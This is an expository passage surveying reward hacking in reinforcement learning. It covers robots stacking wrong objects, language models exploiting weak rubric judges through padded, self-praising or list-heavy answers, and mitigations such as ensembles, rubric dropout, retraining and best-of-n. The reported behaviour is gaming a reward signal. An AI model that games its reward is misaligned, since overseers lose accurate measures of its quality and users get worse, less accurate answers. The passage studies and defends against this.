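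The researchers then made predictions before training on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The original robot chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the right cube, and the scores that mattered for comparison were those of successful stacks, not the average attempt. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase with this decoy in the second position, but not with the two cubes swapped. A third arrangement kept the decoy in the second position but used both the near-red decoy and a blue one in training. With the blue decoy, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot stacked than on its position. Across both decoys,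 scores were higher overall for stacks made from the target's position, so the researchers predicted no increase. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

The table gives five of the nine studies in which Luo and colleagues checked the rule.

| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score of the attempts they compete with | Wrong-object failures before → after training |
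|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer on altered frames | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, Robometer on altered frames | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

The rule predicted the right direction in all nine cases, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions before training. It needs at most 512 attempts by the original robot, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But someone has to know which failure to look for and which attempts it competes with. On the stacking task, a comparison with the overall mean of 0.33 would also have flagged the harmful arrangement, but it would not have reflected the choice the robot was making. Full training can also create behaviour that the original generator never showed, and researchers cannot predict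 that behaviour by measuring the original's outputs.

Gentler optimisation only slowed the damage, because wrong-object failures grew with KL divergence from the start. Changing the reward worked. After each simulated attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, rendered the frames again and scored them with Robometer, so a robot got no credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the drawer task, training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points with almost no increase in wrong-object failures.

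The results carried over to a physical robot arm. In 120 trials for each version, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before reward training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.8% after training on the altered frames. The two trained versions had nearly equal success rates, at 17.5% and 18.3%.

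## Training on rubrics graded by a language model

To audit a learned reward model, someone has to guess which features it favours. With a rubric, developers write those features down before training begins. Since 2025 many have used rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Each prompt comes with its own list of weighted criteria, often written by a language model. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share is the reward:

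$$\hat r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the example of a girl with recurring pain near the eye, chills and double vision. The rubric awards 3 points for diagnosing cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, 3 for calling it an emergency and 1 for mentioning high-dose antibiotics. Two strong answers each scored 18 out of 20.

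The reward models in earlier sections learn what to reward from comparisons and output a single number. A rubric is easier to inspect, and its criteria can be specific to one prompt, but the judge is still a neural network that can be wrong about any of them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a program-checked reward as a rubric with one criterion, such as matching a known solution. Such checks are more reliable than a judge's grades but narrower. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining program-checked rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

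### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic using only rewards that programs could check. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

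For DeepSeek-R1, which also had to answer general questions, the team did use learned reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The final stage raised R1's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of that gain may reflect the preferences of such judges, because DeepSeek had collected the 66,000 judgements using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

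### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a generator exploits its judge. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. They trained it once per field with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as the reward. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore came from the grading, not the rubric.

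Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Field and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
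| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak medical judge, generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise because real improvements become rarer. If 20 of 50 new credits are wrong, the share is 40%. If the number of correct credits then falls from 30 to 10 while the number of wrong ones stays at 20, the share rises to 67%. But the weak judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off, so undeserved credits must have been accumulating. HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the generator's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, compared with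 0.316 at step 450 with the strong judge.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related statement in place of the required one. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

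The evidence against the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, is better than the evidence against the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All the models were also scored out of 100 for their agreement with human experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct.

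Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the error themselves, so they did not need a better judge. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and also recorded the score without the bonus. Ordinary training on health questions raised a small Qwen model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The generator learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to learn this sooner when good answers already showed the feature early in training, as the covariance rule in the previous section would predict. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a generator produced each error by how often the judge accepted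 it, and found that generators first exploited the error with the highest product.

### A warning sign in the generator's own probabilities

Regular grading by three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a warning sign that needs only the generator and the rubrics. It relies on a generator doing far better when its instructions include the rubric. The panel of frontier models gave the untrained medical generator a score of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Successful training should make the generator's ordinary answers more like the ones it writes with the rubric.

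To measure this, the researchers sample answers from the generator with the criteria $C$ in its instructions. They then compute how probable the same generator finds those answers without the criteria:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x,C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y|x)-\log\pi(y|x,C)}{|y|}\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Apart from the division by length, $-\Delta$ is the KL divergence between the generator with the rubric and the generator without it. A value of −0.2 means that a typical token is about 18% less probable without the rubric, and the value approaches zero as the two ways of answering converge.

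In the weak-judge runs, $\Delta$ rose until the middle of training and then levelled off or fell. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the weak judge's own score peaked at or near the end. In the strong-judge runs, $\Delta$ kept rising to the end. Stopping the weak-judge runs at the right moment would not have gained much. In the medical run, the panel's score peaked at 0.379 and was still 0.360 at step 450.

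The gap $\Delta$ can also be misleading if the rubric omits something important. It measures how close the generator has come to answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can keep improving while the answers get worse. This appears to have happened in the medical run with the strong judge.

### What the rubric leaves out

For that run, the three panel models compared the trained generator's answers with the original generator's. They preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% without it. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

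| Quality | Original generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues link this to how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

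Adding material can raise an answer's score even though it makes a false statement more likely. Suppose a rubric gives 18 points for including various facts and 2 points for containing no false statement, so that false statements after the first don't lower the score further. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, going from 10 claims to 30 lowers the chance of an error-free answer from 60% to 21%. This reduces the score by 0.77 points on average, and one extra fact worth a point more than makes up for that.

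The data fit this account. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not test the account by training a generator on more balanced rubrics.

With the stronger judge, the overall rating fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. A perfect judge still could not penalise faults that none of the rubric's criteria mention.

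The size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers worded the rubric-free comparison. They told the panel to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate conciseness among other qualities. No people compared the answers, and patients who want thorough advice might be more forgiving. On HealthBench's questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

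### Errors among the best answers

A rubric can also fail by giving the same score to answers of different quality, as it did with the two diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues show that errors among the best answers do the most harm. Take the reference generator's outputs, rank them from 0 to 1 by predicted reward, and use the rank $u$ as the score. The penalised optimum multiplies each output's probability by $e^{u/\lambda}$. If $t(u)$ is the true rank of an output with predicted rank $u$, the average true rank after training is

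$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\lambda}\,du}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the generator has moved only 1.3 nats, but the top tenth of outputs by predicted rank has 63% of the probability, and the bottom half has less than 1%. The average true rank is 0.90 with a perfect reward model, and it is still 0.90 if the reward model reverses the order of the worst 40% of outputs. Reversing the order of the best 40% instead lowers the average to 0.69, and it falls towards 0.60 as the penalty weakens.

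Rubrics were less accurate at comparing answers from a stronger model, where accuracy matters most. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics for 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with GPT-4.1's direct choices between answers. The rankings matched those choices for 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger one, counting ties as errors.

To improve the rubrics, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two excellent answers and asked for criteria that would separate them. For the girl's diagnosis, the model added criteria that included one about urgent imaging, and the two answers, which had tied, then scored 25 and 22 out of 27. After four such comparisons, accuracy on the stronger pairs rose to between 47.9% and 49.2%.

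They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on health questions with different rewards, including ordinary reward models fitted to GPT-4.1's choices.

| Source of reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, comparisons of the generator's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, comparisons of a strong model's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| First-draft rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
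| Rubric refined with one strong model's answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubric refined with several strong models' answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The first-draft rubric was no better than an ordinary reward model, so the advantage came from the refinement. In longer runs, refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also picked the winners, so the HealthBench scores are more independent evidence. Accuracy on strong pairs cannot fully explain the results, because rubrics refined with several models' answers were slightly less accurate on those pairs than rubrics refined with one model's answers.

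### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) therefore randomly omitted some criteria at each step and graded every answer in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria. They trained the generator on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on other benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

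When the medical generator was trained on all the criteria, its score from the training judge rose to 72%, but its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Dropout, which left out about half the criteria, raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. It hardly changed the peak in medicine, so a developer who could afford regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much, could have done about as well by stopping early. Dropout also reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

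Yang and colleagues' tentative explanation is that randomly leaving out criteria gives training a noisier signal from an exploit that depends on one criterion than from a broad improvement. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads average 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first answer and 1.2 for the second.

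Dropout does not correct what the rubric rewards, because the average lead keeps the same proportions. It also cannot supply a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training and presents this as a complement to methods like dropout.

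## Using several reward models, or retraining one as the generator changes

A reward model gives every output a single score, even when its training data contained nothing similar, and the score alone does not show whether it is reliable. To check, developers can train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons but with different random starting values or a different order of examples. Training pushes the models towards similar scores on familiar outputs. On unfamiliar outputs, the scores depend more on the starting values and the order of examples, so the models should disagree where their scores are unreliable.

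### Combining the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_k$ of $k$ reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty on the variance.

$$\hat r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \hat r_i, \qquad \hat r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i \hat r_i, \qquad \hat r_{\text{var}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}} - \frac{c}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k(\hat r_i - \hat r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

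The constant $c$ sets the price of disagreement. In this invented example with five members, $c$ is 0.5.

| Output | True reward | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Answer that fools one member | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Answer that fools every member | 0.2 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

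A single large error raises the second answer's mean score above the good answer's. The worst-case and variance-penalised scores both correct this. No rule helps with the third answer, because the members agree on the wrong score.

The worst-case rule also needs scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula does not fix the zero point, so two members can agree on every comparison while one scores every answer 10 points lower, and the minimum would then always come from that member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a small penalty on $(\hat r(x,y_c)+\hat r(x,y_r))^2$ to the training loss, which centres the two scores in each pair around zero.

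How much averaging can help depends on how similar the members' errors are. In the earlier model of normally distributed quality and error, suppose that each member's error has variance $\tau^2$ and that any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the mean then has variance $\tau^2\big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\big)$, and the real share of any gain in mean predicted reward is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)}.$$

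If quality and error have equal variance, averaging five reward models instead of using one raises quality's share of the score variance from 50% to 83% when the models' errors are independent, but only to 63% when the errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.5$. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would raise the share only to 67%.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the penalised optimum. As the ensemble size $k$ grows, training on the mean score approaches the result of training on the average of all the reward models that the same procedure could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The errors eventually cancel if that average equals the true reward, but any bias in it remains. The guarantee is weak under strong optimisation (small $\lambda$), because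 the constant in the bound can be as large as $e^{2M/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $M$ is the largest absolute score. For $M = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, that is about 110,000.

### Large benefits with a simulated judge

Coste and colleagues repeated OpenAI's gold-model design with open models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five reward models, built from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In one version, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

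Each ensemble member had 44 million parameters, and best-of-n used up to 12,500 draws, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence. The ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single member with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Gold scores never declined under the worst-case or variance-penalised rule. They declined under the mean rule only when the labels were noisy.

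Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss in gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty of 0.2, which reduced the final gold score considerably.

The researchers also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the generator optimised the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This supports the idea behind ensembles, since optimising the mean moved the generator towards outputs on which the members disagreed. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little.

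### Faults that every member shares

The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained network, so they could have inherited the same faults. To vary the pretraining as well, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built ensembles of five whose members differed either in their random pretraining seed or only in their fine-tuning seed.

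Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of a chat assistant's replies. The third rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the article.

On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest reward models were 71.4% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But more than half the time, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different summaries in a set of 16. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the summaries that the others scored highest.

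In best-of-n on the Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the imitation-trained generator 85.3% of the time on average, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members had different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Conservative rules for combining the members' scores did slightly better than the mean when the members were smaller, but overall the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule did worse.

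Under PPO, the larger T5 reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles from different pretraining runs, where it occurred only with the smallest members. The larger T5 model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons, judged the outputs to have deteriorated more.

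The researchers also looked for ways in which PPO had changed the outputs, and found several that the ensembles had not prevented:

- **Chat replies:** About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the training data were in list format. After training against the ensemble, the share was about 50%.
- **Reddit summaries:** Average length doubled, and so did the amount of text copied from the post.
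- **News summaries:** They became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contradict the article but also less informative.

Members can agree on such outputs even when they are far from the training data. Suppose that all five learn to reward length, by 0.01 points per word on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between members. At $L$ words, the variance-penalised score with $c = 0.5$ has gained

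$$0.01\,L - 0.5\,(0.001\,L)^2,$$

which keeps rising until the answer is 10,000 words long. The worst-case score never stops rising, as long as every member gives some credit for length.

### Why the results differ

The source of the labels probably helps explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. They added errors to their labels at random, and random errors do not consistently favour any one feature. Human comparisons can be consistently biased, for example towards longer summaries, and every ensemble member trained on them can learn that bias. Ensemble diversity cannot explain the difference, since Coste and colleagues' ensembles varied only in fine-tuning, the weaker of the two kinds of diversity.

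The gold model's scores were also the measure of quality. If the gold model gave lists scores as high as the ensemble did, a generator that learned to write lists would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed the lists by examining the outputs.

The PPO runs by Eisenstein and colleagues may also have been more likely to expose errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate generator almost to convergence at each penalty strength, while Coste and colleagues measured reward and divergence during training. A generator partway through a run, Eisenstein and colleagues point out, may not yet have found the highest predicted reward possible at its current divergence.

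### Cheaper versions

Scoring an output with five reward models takes about five times as much computation as scoring it with one. Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoid this extra computation. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) explains that the method averages the weights of several trained reward models into one network, with parameters $\bar\phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \phi_i$, instead of using the models as an ensemble. If the original models' parameters are close together, the network's score is approximately the mean of their scores.

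Averaging the members' weights into a single network removes the information about where they disagreed, so the worst-case and variance-penalised rules can't be used. Averaging also normally requires members with the same pretraining, because separately pretrained networks tend to store similar features in different places. It therefore excludes the differences in pretraining that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, who note that work on weight averaging had considered only ensembles with different fine-tuning.

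Another way to save computation is to put several scoring layers on one shared network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three such layers with three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. Generators trained with PPO against either version received similar scores from a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters. The shared version needed only one training pass over the comparisons, compared with three for each separate model.

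### Collecting new comparisons

An ensemble learns nothing new about the outputs that the generator starts to produce during training. Developers can instead stop from time to time, have people compare the generator's latest outputs, and retrain the reward model on the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts how much this should help. By its formula for reinforcement learning, a single reward model gives a gain of $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ at distance $d$. With $k$ rounds of distance $d/k$, each with a fresh reward model, the total is

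$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta\,d\log k.$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds adds an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$, so going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. Retraining does not change the term with $\alpha$, so it would not reduce the losses from random noise in the scores.

The formula also implies that $k$ rounds multiply both the distance at the peak and the gain there by $k$. Enough retraining would then allow unlimited improvement, which cannot be right. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, although improvements should become harder to find as outputs get better. It also assumes that the distances of successive rounds add up, based on the observation that $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in OpenAI's runs. Gao and colleagues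 expected the formula to fail for very short rounds and did not test the prediction.

### Can retraining make errors worse?

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that repeatedly retraining the reward model can fail badly. The generator's outputs become the reward model's next training data, so changing the generator also changes the reward model. Standard training ignores this effect. They argue that the generator then exploits the reward model's errors, and that retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces them. They call this alignment collapse.

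To derive a correction, they suppose that the reward model is fully retrained after every change to the generator, and differentiate the generator's objective through that retraining. The result is ordinary reward training with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\big\rangle.$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters change when retraining gives the output $y$ slightly more weight, and $\bar g$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the average predicted reward fastest. The added term therefore estimates how much producing $y$ now would raise predicted rewards after retraining.

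Computing this exactly is impractical for a large network. The researchers' approximation considers only how retraining on an output would change that output's own score. If the reward model learns true rewards by minimising squared error, the correction is proportional to

$$-\big(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi \hat r(x,y)\|^2.$$

It lowers the reward for overrated outputs and raises it for underrated ones, most strongly where retraining would easily change the score. The approximation may be safer than the exact term, which would also reward outputs, good or bad, for making the next reward model give higher scores overall.

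The true reward $r$ is unknown, so a second version estimates the error from the two most recent reward models. If retraining has just lowered an output's score, the output was probably overrated, and the correction lowers its reward further.

It is not obvious why retraining would reinforce errors, since an accurate label for an overrated output should lower its score, and the correction relies on this. Part of the answer may be that some reward models are too simple to represent the true reward, so fixing one error creates another. In small simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was particularly likely with such models, and that larger reward models often did much better under standard retraining.

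They also tested the correction on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the generator wrote eight answers and was trained to imitate the one with the highest reward. A frozen Llama model of the same size supplied the comparisons in place of people, and retraining changed only the reward model's final layer. Another language model then compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

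| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeller's preferences, against standard retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from successive reward models, against standard retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain is hard to interpret because that version used the labeller while choosing among the eight answers, and this extra information alone may explain why it did better. A developer could use the estimated correction in practice, but its advantage was small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.03.

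### Repair without new labels

New human comparisons are expensive, and two methods from 2026 retrain the reward model without them. One is R2M, described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). It also gives the reward model the generator's hidden states, the internal vectors the generator computes as it processes each token. These vectors change during training, so they carry information about how the generator has changed. A small added module combines them with the reward model's own representation of the answer.

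After each training step, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new comparison, with the higher-scoring one as the winner. A second term in the loss widens the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. R2M updates only the added module and the scoring layer, which keeps the amount of computation low.

The researchers tested the method with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each output's score with the average score of the others in its group. The table shows length-adjusted win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries.

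| Reward model during training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no retraining | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Retraining on the model's own rankings helped with chat but made the summaries worse. Adding hidden states without retraining made results worse on both tasks, so the benefit came from combining the two. In the Llama run, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The chat answers were also shorter than with a fixed reward model, so the gain did not come from longer answers.

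*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the generator's average score on a prompt. Answers scoring clearly above this average become positive examples, and those clearly below it become negative ones. Retraining then pushes their scores further from the average. The reward model's mean accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Training a generator with the improved reward model raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 54.2%.

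R2M and SAVE both take their labels from the reward model they are meant to repair. In the first section's example, the reward model gave the worst output, C, the highest score. R2M would label C the winner whenever it appeared in a group with A or B, and SAVE would count it as a positive example if its score was far enough above the average. Retraining could therefore strengthen the error. The accuracy figures do not rule this out, because they come from existing sets of comparisons and not from the outputs of a generator that had learned to exploit the reward model.

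## What choosing among several outputs limits, and where it fails

Ensembles and retraining are meant to make the predicted reward more accurate. Re-ranking limits the harm an inaccurate prediction can do, because re-ranking can only return outputs the unmodified generator has written. For best-of-n, this limit is guaranteed however bad the reward model is.

### No output becomes more than n times as common

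Best-of-n can return an output $y$ only if $y$ is among the $n$ draws. Each draw is $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y|x)$, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. With $\pi_n$ for the distribution of the selected output, this gives

$$\pi_n(y|x)\ \le\ 1-\big(1-\pi_0(y|x)\big)^n\ \le\ n\,\pi_0(y|x).$$

The same argument applies to any group of outputs. If a share $q$ of the reference generator's outputs to a prompt have some fault, the selected output has that fault with probability at most $nq$. In the first section's three-output example, the reward model gives its highest score to the worst output, C, which the reference generator produces 2% of the time. Best-of-4 returns C 7.8% of the time, just under the bound of 8%. At $n = 16$, it returns C 28% of the time, and the bound is 32%. At $n = 64$, it returns C 73% of the time, and the bound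 is uninformative because it exceeds 100% (it is 128%).

The guarantee is therefore useful against rare faults, where a limit on KL divergence is weak. A generator can raise a fault from one output in a million to one in ten at a divergence of only 1.06 nats. Best-of-8 can have a divergence of 1.20 nats, by the formula in the first section, but it can raise the same fault to at most eight in a million. Re-ranking could hardly have caused the English-to-German system to translate hundreds of unrelated sentences as a hotel review, because its imitation-trained version would almost never have generated the review as a candidate. The bound gives little protection against common faults. If a chatbot flatters the user in 15% of its replies and the reward model always scores flattery higher, best-of-8 returns a flattering reply 73% of the time. A fault's base rate also varies by prompt, and may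 be far higher on unusual or hostile ones.

With re-ranking, a developer who finds a fault can also lower $n$ or replace the reward model, and the change takes effect with the next answer. OpenAI could not remove the goblins from its models as quickly, because training had already put them into the parameters and the fine-tuning data. Re-ranking also lets a developer compare the rejected candidates with the one the reward model scored highest.

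The main drawback of choosing among several outputs is the extra computation for every answer. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which spend extra computation on each query, often use related techniques. The bound also limits improvement, because good outputs cannot become more than $n$ times as common either. If one output in 1,000 solves a problem, 64 draws contain a solution only 6% of the time.

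A scorer that is a capable model may do better by answering the question itself than by choosing among another model's answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this on questions about videos. On one benchmark, a model called Muse was 1.08 points less accurate when choosing among another model's answers than when answering alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the scorer, choosing was more accurate.

### Re-ranking against reinforcement learning in WebGPT

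In *WebGPT*, an early OpenAI experiment, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared re-ranking with reinforcement learning on a harder task than summarisation. They trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web, following links and quoting passages as references. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations for imitation and 21,500 comparisons of answers, and used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train reward models. They then used the reward models either to train the generator with PPO and a KL penalty or to pick the highest-scoring of several answers (best-of-n).

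When the generators had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation-trained generator's answers 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO-trained generator's answers to the imitation-trained generator's 58% of the time. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Applying best-of-n to the PPO-trained generator gave little benefit over applying it to the imitation-trained generator.

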